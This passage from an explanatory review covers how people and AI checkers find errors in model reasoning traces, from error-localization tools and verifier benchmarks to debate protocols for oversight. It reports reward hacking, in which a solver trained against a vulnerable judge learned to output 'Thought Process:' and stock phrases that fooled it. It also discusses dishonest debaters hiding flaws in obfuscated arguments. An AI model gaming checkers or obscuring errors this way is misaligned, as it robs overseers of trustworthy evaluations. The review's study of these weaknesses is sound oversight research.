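One of the medical traces concerns a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 contains a premature, unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 are reasonable points about genes and the immune system, but step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", when beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. The forward-only method picked step 5, and PRO picked step 2, which was the labelled origin. But step 5 is false regardless of step 2, so correcting only step 2 would leave an error in the trace.

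### Keeping track of what each case assumes

Some steps look wrong only to a reader who remembers an assumption from much earlier. To catch these, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, record everything a trace has established so far in a tree that branches wherever the trace splits into cases. A language model translates each step into a simple operation, such as deriving a result, assuming something or rejecting a case. An ordinary program then adds the operation to the tree, and fixed rules compare each step with what the trace had established by that point.

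In one logic puzzle, a trace from the model Qwen3-8B splits into two cases at step 66. Step 90 contradicts the assumption behind the first case, and step 112 correctly withdraws that case. A process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, missed step 90, where the trace went wrong, and instead flagged step 112, where it recovered.

Li and colleagues tested ARBOR on logic puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers. Four researchers in natural language processing reviewed the flagged steps. For deductions that the earlier steps did not support, the results were:

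| Method | Flagged steps that reviewers confirmed | Confirmed errors that the method flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| Process reward model | 9% | 9% |
| Low confidence in the model's own words | 11% | 11% |

The last column counts only errors that at least one method flagged, so the true share of errors that ARBOR finds may be lower. The reward model was also at a disadvantage, because its developers had trained it on mathematics.

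The same traces help explain which errors lead to wrong answers. When Qwen3-8B derived a result that did not follow from its earlier steps, its own checks caught the mistake less than a third of the time. The model reached most of its wrong answers, but few of its right ones, through such steps. The odds of a wrong answer were 2.9 times as high for traces with at least one such step as for traces of the same length on the same task without one.

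However, ARBOR does not avoid the work of solving the problem. To decide whether a case can still succeed, its program consults the puzzle's unique solution, works through the remaining numbers, or runs a planner. These methods are suitable for studying how models fail on puzzles, but a reader checking an unfamiliar proof has no equivalent. Li and colleagues exclude proofs from ARBOR's scope, and they would have to retune the part that uses a language model for traces from models outside the Qwen3 family. A reader can still borrow ARBOR's record-keeping by writing down what each case assumes and checking each step against all the assumptions in force at that point, as well as against the line before it.

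### How well people find the wrong step

Experts often agree that a trace is wrong but disagree about where. Yeadon and colleagues asked physicists to mark the first step that commits to a false claim, rather than the step most responsible for the wrong answer, because responsibility is harder to judge. In a pilot with six annotators and 18 traces, two annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether there was an error. They named the same step only 43.4% of the time, and came within one step of each other 64.3% of the time. The main study compared the physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two AI models. In traces where both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance.

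This makes any localization score depend partly on whose label counts as correct. Researchers can avoid the problem by planting the errors themselves, as Lim and colleagues did when they compared six layouts. Each of 50 participants judged one problem in all six layouts, some with a planted error and some without.

| Layout | Planted error located | False alarms on sound traces | Favourite layout of |
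|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| The most common of several solutions, with an agreement score | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| A plan, then the solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template, then the solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain text did best at both locating errors and avoiding false alarms, though slightly more people preferred the plan-first layout (13 against 11). The difference between these two layouts in locating errors is large enough to take seriously even in a small study. The difference in false alarms (7.7% against 19.2%) is too small for that, since it would correspond to 2 and 5 false alarms among 26 judgements.

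The traces averaged about four steps, and every planted error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Nobody had to find a missing step, the flaw that readers most often overlooked in the earlier experiment by Park and colleagues. The layouts also came from different prompts, so the error may have been easier to see in some than in others.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 students school math word problems with worked solutions of four to seven steps. Students who read the solutions as plain text identified the exact wrong step 66.1% of the time. Those who saw the same solutions as an interactive graph, with arrows from each quantity to the ones calculated from it, did so 85.2% of the time. The rate was 79.3% for an interactive version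 with highlighted text and 80.1% for one that resembled computer code.

The two studies' results may differ because arrows show what each step uses, while a plan adds text to read without showing this. Neither study tested that explanation. The interactive versions also had colours, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the solution, so the arrows may not account for all of the improvement. Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time. The graph group was right 85.6% of the time when judging whether solutions were correct. The figures for finding the exact step are more informative, because a student could not reach them by calling every solution wrong, but the experiment provides very little evidence about false alarms.

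In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users of reasoning models described what makes long reasoning traces hard to read. They found the traces repetitive, and lost the connection between premises and conclusions when a model went back and revised its work. To check a claim, they often had to search the web or rely on their own knowledge.

The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that splits the trace into sentences and links each one to its premises as Mukherjee and colleagues proposed. It looks up factual claims on the web and translates logical steps into formulas that a program can test. Suspected errors appear in red on a diagram, along with the later steps that depend on them.

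A mathematics student used ReasonDiag on a 97-step trace about digits in a subtraction. She started at the final answer, where a red outline showed that it depended on a suspected error, and followed the red links back. They led to a step where the model should have borrowed one from the thousands but had not reduced the thousands digit. Another participant, working on a trace about a baseball player's statistics, followed the answer back to figures that the model had first given with the words "but I'm not sure". Later steps used these figures as fact, although the model had found no new evidence for them.

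So the tool let people start at the answer and follow its dependencies without reading everything in order. We don't know whether it made them more accurate, because nobody measured how many errors they found and there was no group without the tool. The sixteen participants rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors, but ratings like this are weak evidence, since people in the study by Lim and colleagues slightly preferred a layout that made errors harder to find. One user of the tool also said that working out why a step was wrong still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

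The red marks need checking too. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, the tool's detector caught 80.1% of the errors on average, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Asking GPT-5 for a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence caught fewer errors (65.8%), but a larger share of its flags were correct (43.2%). About 44% of the tool's false alarms arose when it wrongly flagged an early step and then marked later steps because they depended on it. A user who sees a long run of red steps should therefore check the earliest one first, because if that step is sound, many of the later marks may be mistaken too.

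Errors are even harder to locate in the logs of AI agents, which record actions as well as reasoning. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science looked for the step that had caused each failure. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the wrong steps in agents' logs, then judged whether each lesser error had been repaired, had persisted or had stayed harmless. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.538 on which steps were wrong and 0.378 on what happened afterwards. Deciding whether an error matters can therefore be even harder than finding it. A reviewer who sets an error aside as unused should write down which links led to that decision so that someone else can check them.

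## Using AI models to check the steps

People find long traces tiring to check and often disagree about where they fail, so many researchers use another AI model to check them. A model can read a hundred steps in a few minutes and repeat the check as many times as needed. But it can miss the same errors as the model that wrote the trace. Anyone who relies on an AI checker needs to know how often it passes flawed traces, how often it rejects sound ones, and how much a second check adds.

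### Scores, critiques and hidden labels

Some checkers, called reward models, give only a number. They have this name because developers use the scores as rewards in training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give one score to a whole response, from process reward models, which score each step.

The meaning of a process reward model's score depends on the labels the model learned from. Some developers pay people to mark steps as right or wrong, but this is slow and people make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used collection, are wrong.

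Other developers use no human labels and score a step by its utility, which they estimate from how often a model that continues from the step reaches the known answer. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. Since 7 leaves remainder 2, the trace works with powers of 2 instead, but its next step states that 2³ and 2⁴ both leave remainder 1. This is true of 2⁴, which is 16, but 2³ is 8 and leaves remainder 3. Because 100 is a multiple of 4, a model that continues with fourth powers still gets the right answer, 1. If nine out of ten continuations do this, the false step scores 0.9. A step that begins multiplying out a hundred sevens would score badly, even though it contains no error.

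Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hard2Verify* that process reward models measure whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct. This warning fits models trained on whether continuations from a step reach the right answer better than it fits models trained on human labels. Wording can also mislead process reward models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to score highly with a process reward model, then found that rephrasing its responses erased 43% of the gain in its scores.

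The second kind of checker is an ordinary language model told to examine each step and explain what is wrong. Its main advantage is that readers can check its explanation, whereas a score of 0.2 gives them nothing to check. For example, one line of arithmetic was enough to confirm that the earlier olympiad solution had overlooked a root.

A model's verdicts depend heavily on its instructions. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B with different prompts for judging proofs from 2025 competitions. With a general prompt, the model accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, those figures were 87% and 58%.

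A less obvious approach works backwards from the answer. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, give each step a hidden label, 1 for true and 0 for false. For a question x, a trace z and the correct answer y*, they look for the list of labels v with a high value of

R(v) = P(v | x, z) × P(y* | x, z, v).

The first factor is the probability a language model assigns to the labels after reading the trace. The second is the probability it assigns to the correct answer once the labels are attached. For example, suppose the trace is "Every cat is a reptile. Tom is a cat. So Tom is a reptile", and the correct answer is that Tom is not a reptile. The model would give that answer a very low probability if all three labels are 1, and a much higher one if the first and last labels are 0.

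A trace of 20 steps has more than a million possible lists of labels, so Kim and colleagues try only some of them. They build a first guess one label at a time, then repeatedly pick a step at random and flip its label. They keep the flip if it raises R, and otherwise keep it with probability R(new)/R(old), so that the search can escape from a poor guess.

In tests on four small open-weight models, the search labelled 91% to 96% of the steps correctly on artificial logic puzzles. Asking the same models directly for the labels, with the correct answer provided, gave 54% to 69% at best. The advantage was smaller on school word problems, where the search labelled 61% to 75% of the steps correctly, compared with 57% to 70% for asking directly.

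The search needs the correct answer, which a reader usually doesn't have. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a second model to reproduce the search's labels without seeing the answer. It labelled about 96% of the steps correctly on logic puzzles both shorter and longer than those in its training. But nearly all these errors were planted, and in the logic puzzles a planted error is just a true statement with a "not" added or removed. The labels also depend on the answer, so the method would probably be little help with the earlier trace about friendship, whose conclusion is true whether or not the last step follows.

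### How much checkers miss

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test checkers on strong models' mistakes. They took 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked 780 as wrong, including any step that was derived from an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification.

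Two measures summarise a checker's results. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of correct items it passes and the share of wrong ones it catches. *Balanced F1* is the harmonic mean of the same two shares, so it is low if either share is low. A checker that passes everything has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of zero.

| Checker | Steps: balanced accuracy | Steps: balanced F1 | First error: balanced accuracy | First error: balanced F1 |
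|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 83.1 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 18.4 | 49.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 37.3 |

The weak checkers failed by passing nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones (calculated from its two step-level scores).

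The last row is a process reward model. It scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older test of finding the first error. The two scores are hard to compare because ProcessBench has easier problems and solutions from weaker models, and only about 10% of its questions are open-ended, compared with 78.5% in Hard2Verify. A scorer that learned to predict short final answers has less evidence to use when the task is a proof.

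Two side results can help anyone writing instructions for a checker. GPT-5 found the first error more reliably when asked to judge every step than when asked to name the first wrong one (a balanced accuracy of 76.7% instead of 70.6%), but some weaker models did worse when judging every step. All three models that were allowed to reason longer before the verdict did better.

These are 2025 models. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer ones on 888 AI-written proofs, at undergraduate and doctoral level, that experts had marked. It also used another model to compare each checker's reasons with the experts' notes.

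| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

When GPT-5.5 rejected a flawed proof, its reasons were wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. This may not matter to a reader who only wants a verdict, but someone using those reasons to fix the proof could end up working on the wrong step.

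The table also shows that a model that solves problems well can be a lenient checker. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote more correct undergraduate proofs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet it accepted 62% of the flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example in objecting to a conventional omission or a choice of notation. Asking for two lists, one of errors that break the argument and one of slips, may partly fix this. Kong and colleagues had their experts do so because the first error in a proof is often a slip and the one that breaks the argument comes later.

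All these percentages are lower than they would be on ordinary proofs, since Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an AI checker had wavered. Stronger models have also appeared since. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (October 2026) reports results for two of them on a different task, deciding whether AI agents had met 2,586 set criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol got only 65 wrong and Claude Fable 5.1 only 78. Those results don't carry over to proofs, because a set criterion specifies what to look for, while an error in a proof can be anywhere and of any kind.

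Wrong answers from stronger models are also harder for a checker to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. A checker that did well on older models' traces may therefore do worse on traces from newer, stronger models.

Test scores can also be a poor measure of how well a model checks proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that judges proofs without using the mathematics. It rejects any proof whose problem mentions a triangle, accepts the rest if they contain a line of three dashes, and rejects everything else. On one popular collection of graded proofs, the rule was right 65% of the time, ahead of GPT-4.1. It worked because models were bad at geometry, and the OpenAI models that wrote most of the correct proofs often separated sections with dashes.

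### Rewriting a proof as modules

When a checker reads a long proof in one go, it has to keep every definition and assumption in view. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, break the task up. Their method, block verification, borrows the structure of proofs in formal languages such as Lean but keeps the text in ordinary English. It has four stages:

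1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion, a short proof, and which other modules it uses. Circular use is not allowed.
2. The model checks each module alone. It sees the premises and conclusions of the modules cited there, but not their proofs. It takes those conclusions as established, and checks that their premises hold at the point of use.
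3. The model reads all the objections together and weighs them against a description of how strict to be. A typo may matter to someone about to publish, and not to someone who only wants to know if the theorem is proved.
4. The whole process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

The premises are like the lists used to trace a conclusion back to what it depends on, except that here someone has to write them out in full.

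A solution to a 2024 Olympiad problem shows why the rewriting helps. An early module proves that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as proof that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. A reader of the original text only vaguely remembers the earlier result when they reach the lemma. The rewritten version puts the two statements next to each other, and the checker rejected the lemma.

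Barkallah and colleagues compared block verification with giving the same model the original proof and asking it to find the errors. On the competition solutions in Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but block verification raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

The second test was much harder. It used 100 research papers from arXiv, an online archive, whose authors later admitted an error in a particular lemma or theorem. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors. Block verification found more of them and again raised fewer objections that matched no known error. Some of those objections may have been right, because authors only report the errors they know about.

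The third test most closely resembles the task of someone reading AI-written mathematics. It used proofs from the First Proof project, in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and then referee the proofs that AI systems submit. Barkallah and colleagues selected 16 submissions on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with 24 errors in total. In a single run with GPT-5.5, block verification found 66% of the errors and direct checking found 54%. About three quarters of the objections were right with each method. The difference is about three errors, which is weak evidence on its own, but the two larger tests also favored block verification.

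The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time on the competition problems, and every reduced version did worse than the full one. The rewritten proof was still easier to check than the original when the model read it in one go, so some of the gain comes from stating the premises rather than from working in small pieces. Splitting the original proof into steps and checking each one did worse than the full method, whether or not the model could see the rest of the solution. Mahdavi and colleagues also found no improvement from judging steps separately.

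The rewrite may be unfaithful to the trace. If the model fills a gap while rewriting, the checker will approve an argument that isn't in the trace, and if the model garbles a sound step, the checker will flag an error that isn't there. Barkallah and colleagues have the model compare the two versions and patch any differences, for a limited number of rounds. Without this step, the results were worse, but still better than with direct checking. For the First Proof submissions, they saved money by rewriting each proof once and running all the checks on that version, so if the rewrite removed an error, none of the checks could find it.

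A gap can also reappear as a premise, so that the module is valid but the argument assumes something it should have proved. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) measures this in proofs about computer programs. On 146 tasks for which two models, Sol and Luna, both had accepted proofs, assumptions covered about 7% of the statements in Sol's proofs and 77% of those in Luna's. In some proofs from the same experiments, every claim was valid but the claims together did not make a valid argument.

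A reader can guard against much of this without reading every module. They can compare the final module with the original question, as Barkallah and colleagues did in the First Proof test, and then check where each premise came from. Any premise that is neither in the question nor proved by another module needs a source.

### Rejecting a trace on a single objection

The fourth stage of block verification is an example of *pessimistic aggregation*: several checks run separately, and a single objection is enough to reject. The more familiar alternative is a majority vote. For finding errors it works badly, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a subtle error catches the checker's attention in 30% of passes. Over five passes, the chance that at least one notices it is

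1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

A majority vote requires three or more checks to find the error, and the chance of that is about 16%. Voting does worse than a single pass here because a check that finds the error alone is outvoted.

As this predicts, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that results on Olympiad solutions improved steadily with more pessimistic passes but hardly changed with more votes. Pandit and colleagues had also found that voting made no real difference.

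Huang and colleagues then narrowed the focus of successive passes. The first pass covers the whole proof, the next two focus on half each, and the next four on a quarter each. The process stops at the first objection, so bad proofs take little compute to check. With GPT-5-mini and 300 solutions, this raised the share of flawed solutions caught from about 68% (calculated from the published scores) to 84%, but lowered the share of sound solutions accepted from 92% to 86%.

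Everything depends on the quality of the objections, since one bad objection can sink a good proof. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the cases in which a checker had rejected a solution that the benchmark labelled as correct:

| Checker | Real, serious error | Minor slip | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

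Many of the stronger models' apparent false alarms were real errors that the human graders had missed, so published scores understate how good these models are at checking. The opposite is true of the small Qwen model, and rejecting a proof whenever it raises any objection would mostly produce more unfounded rejections.

### How much confidence several passes give

Suppose 60% of the traces that reach a checker are sound, and that the checker passes 90% of the sound ones and 15% of the flawed ones. Here is what happens to 1,000 traces:

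| | Sound traces accepted | Flawed traces accepted | Accepted traces that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| One pass | 540 | 60 | 90% |
| Three independent passes | 437 | 1 | 99.7% |
| Three passes, if 40 flawed traces fool every checker | 437 | 40 | 92% |

The third row comes from 600 × 0.9³ and 400 × 0.15³. Confidence rises to 99.7%, but the three passes also reject 27% of the sound traces.

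The last row shows what happens if the passes are not independent because 10% of the flawed traces, 40 in all, contain an error that no checker detects. A single pass still lets through 60 flawed traces, consisting of these 40 and 20 of the other 360. Two more passes remove nearly all of the 20 but none of the 40.

Further passes then lower confidence. After ten, only 209 sound traces remain alongside the same 40 flawed ones, which brings it down to 84%. In practice, confidence would probably fall more slowly, because some sound traces are so clear that no checker ever flags them, but it can't rise much above 92%.

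*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a rule for when to stop checking. The reader starts with a value of 1 and, after each passed check, multiplies it by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes that check. The reader accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, which keeps the probability of accepting a false claim to at most δ. For a 1% risk, the value must reach 100. With q = 0.15, it rises to 6.7, then 44, then 296, so three passed checks are enough.

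The rule works only if q is accurate for claims that have already passed the earlier checks. In the last row of the table, 60 flawed traces survive the first pass and 41 of those survive the second. So q is 0.15 for the first check, about 0.69 for the second and nearly 1 for the third. The risk levels off near 10%, and no number of checks of this kind can bring it below that. The limit must also allow for the reader's own mistakes in carrying out the check.

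The initial share of sound traces matters just as much. If only 10% are sound, one pass from the same checker leaves 90 sound traces and 135 flawed ones, so an accepted trace is more likely to be flawed than sound. Because correct proofs were scarce in the collection studied by Mahdavi and colleagues, the Qwen model could accept nearly all of them and still be wrong about most of the proofs it accepted.

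The error rates in this example are also too low for difficult proofs. With the rates Kong and colleagues measured, if 60% of proofs are sound, one pass gives about 82% confidence with GPT-5.5 and about 70% with Claude Opus 4.8.

### Shared blind spots

Another result from Kong and colleagues gives an estimate of how far real checks are from independent. They trained a checker that accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of flawed ones, then required it to accept a proof on all eight passes. If the passes had been independent, fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000 would have survived, along with only 19% of the valid proofs. On the 94 test proofs, 15% of the flawed ones and 79% of the valid ones survived. The extra passes mostly repeated the first verdict, but they were worth having because they caught about a third of the flawed proofs that a single pass let through.

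One might hope to avoid this by using models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or has no bearing on another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.1, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same sort could never bring this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

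These figures may exaggerate the problem for proofs. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and people often disagree about such sentences. Several of the models were also old by 2026. But Mahdavi and colleagues saw something similar with mathematical proofs, where averaging different judges' scores generally did no better than the best judge alone.

It is less clear whether a model is worse at catching its own errors than other models' errors. In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may simply have been harder to find.

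The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically. The models' objections often save time, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because their errors are correlated.

A checker that helped to train a model is a poor choice for checking that model's traces, since training has already rewarded any errors the checker misses. Gupta and Joshi recount experiments in which some AI judges approved responses that consisted of a single colon or a stock opening phrase. Such responses fooled Llama-3-70B about 81% of the time on average and OpenAI's o1 about 6% of the time. When researchers used a vulnerable judge to train a solver, 94% of the solver's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

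Checkers can also approve arguments for false claims. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, cites two relevant tests. In QEDBench, AI judges in some cases gave near-perfect scores to demonstrably false derivations. In BrokenMath, researchers gave models corrupted theorems, and even the strongest model, from 2025, "proved" about 29% of them without noticing the errors. A checker faces much the same problem as a solver, because a model that takes the claim for granted will read each step as support for it.

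Telling the checker to refute the argument may help. Koren had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory while OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them, and the pair caught three of its own false claims. When Claude worked alone in a single careful pass, it produced the most polished text, but also the least checked. Koren tested only one problem with one pair of models, and describes the draft's mathematics as unverified.

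A reader can test a checker for this weakness before relying on it. The reader takes a sound proof on the same subject, changes the theorem to make it false, edits the last few lines to match, and sees whether the checker reports an error. Planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, so passing this test is only weak evidence that a checker is reliable, but a checker that fails it should not be trusted with the real trace.

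## Letting two solvers dispute until one step decides

An AI checker can read every step of a trace and still miss the wrong one. If two solvers get different results on the same problem, a judge can use their disagreement to find a step where at least one of them is wrong. In the best case, the judge has to check only that step.

### Halving a disputed computation

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) develops this method for a weak computer that asks several powerful servers to run a program and gets different results back. Suppose the program starts with the number 3, then squares the number and keeps the last six digits, 1,024 times in a row. Solvers A and B agree on the start but report different final numbers. The judge asks both for their number after step 512. If the answers match, the solvers diverge somewhere in the second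 half, and if not, they diverge in the first. The judge then asks about the middle of that half, and so on.

Say B makes a slip at step 700 and all its later numbers are wrong:

| Round | Judge asks for the number after step | Answers | Dispute now lies between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | same | 512 and 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | different | 512 and 768 |
| 3 | 640 | same | 640 and 768 |
| 4 | 704 | different | 640 and 704 |
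| 5 | 672 | same | 672 and 704 |
| 6 | 688 | same | 688 and 704 |
| 7 | 696 | same | 696 and 704 |
| 8 | 700 | different | 696 and 700 |
| 9 | 698 | same | 698 and 700 |
| 10 | 699 | same | 699 and 700 |

The judge now has one number for step 699, which both solvers accept, and two different numbers for step 700. The judge squares the number for step 699 and finds that A is right. This check took ten rounds of questions and one multiplication, instead of 1,024 multiplications. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a million steps take 20 rounds and a billion take 30. The number of mistakes B makes doesn't matter, because the disputed stretch always begins with a number on which the solvers agree and ends with one on which they differ.

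The method needs exact states because the judge has to tell whether two states are the same. A real program's state may fill gigabytes of memory, so the solvers can instead send a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the state. Canetti and colleagues use collision-resistant hashes, for which nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same hash.

The steps also have to be deterministic, so that two solvers that make no mistakes get identical results. Ordinary computer arithmetic can break this condition. Most programming languages return 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. *Verde* (2025), which adapts the method to AI models, therefore includes a library of operations that give identical results on different hardware. *Verde* narrows a dispute first to one step of training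 or running the model, then to one operation within that step. At least two servers have to run the whole program, so the total computation at least doubles, though it stays below ten times the original.

The method also needs at least one honest solver, meaning one whose states are all right. Any state on which both solvers agree is then right, and the honest one wins at the last step. One honest solver is enough against any number of others, because the judge redoes a step instead of counting votes. But if both solvers make the same mistake, they have nothing to dispute, and if they make different mistakes, the one that wins the last step may still have the wrong result. Two AI models with the same blind spots are therefore no safer as solvers than as checkers.

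*Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one commercial application already uses a protocol from the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), to give competing parties a reason to be truthful. Halving works on a trace when both solvers follow the same fixed procedure, such as keeping a long running total or executing a program. It can also settle which output a language model gives for a question, but not whether that output is true.

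### Disputing an argument in prose

Two prose proofs seldom have a common halfway point where a judge could compare them, since one may use induction and the other a counting argument. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the solvers choose what to dispute. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. Each system can attack the weakest step in the other's argument. The other defends that step with smaller ones, and the attacks continue until the judge can decide a single small claim directly.

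*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an author and a critic disputing a large change to a computer program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function to show that the value is right. The critic picks one line of that trace and says a library function behaves differently than the author assumes. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that a different version is installed. The judge can look up the version number without reading the rest of the code.

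In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle the same wide range of problems as the interactive proofs described earlier. But that result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and it ignores human error. It also depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. *AI safety via debate* reported only one experiment, on images of handwritten digits, and debate in ordinary language was still a proposal at the time.

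### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem seen in debates between people. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them.

Suppose Alice claims that a number N with hundreds of digits is prime. N is the product of two large primes, but neither she nor her opponent Bob can find them. Bob has run the Miller-Rabin test, so he knows that N is composite. Alice argues that no number from 2 to √N divides N, and splits this into two claims, one for the lower half of the range and one for the upper half. One of the claims is false. If N were 8,051, Bob could find the factor 83 and name the half that contains it. With a number this large, he has to guess at every split, and after ten splits there is only a 1 in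 1,024 chance that the remaining range contains the factor. The debate will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor, where Alice is right.

Halving worked for the computation because the honest solver had carried out every step and knew its own state at each point. Here nobody has done the divisions. Bob could show the judge his Miller-Rabin result, but in a dispute without such a test he may have only good grounds for thinking the conclusion is false. He can then say there must be a flaw somewhere, but he could say the same about a long sound argument. If the judge accepts this objection, sound arguments will lose, and if the judge rejects it, obfuscated ones will win.

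In an early reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presented protocols in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own version is short.

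Prover-estimator debate, the newer protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the argument short and changes the critic's job:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that claim in the same way, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

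Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of N into 1,000 groups. Bob knows that the smaller prime factor is in one of them but not which, so he gives each group a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. To beat him, Alice has to pick a group where that estimate is clearly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. If neither side can find a flaw in the estimates, Bob wins.

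Bob can also defeat some sound arguments in the same way. Even if N were prime, he could say 99.9% for every group, and Alice could gain almost nothing by showing that one of them deserved 100%. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have a large effect on whether the main claim is true. A proof that depends on a thousand claims all being exactly right isn't stable, so Alice would need to find a stable argument instead, and for some true claims she may not be able to.

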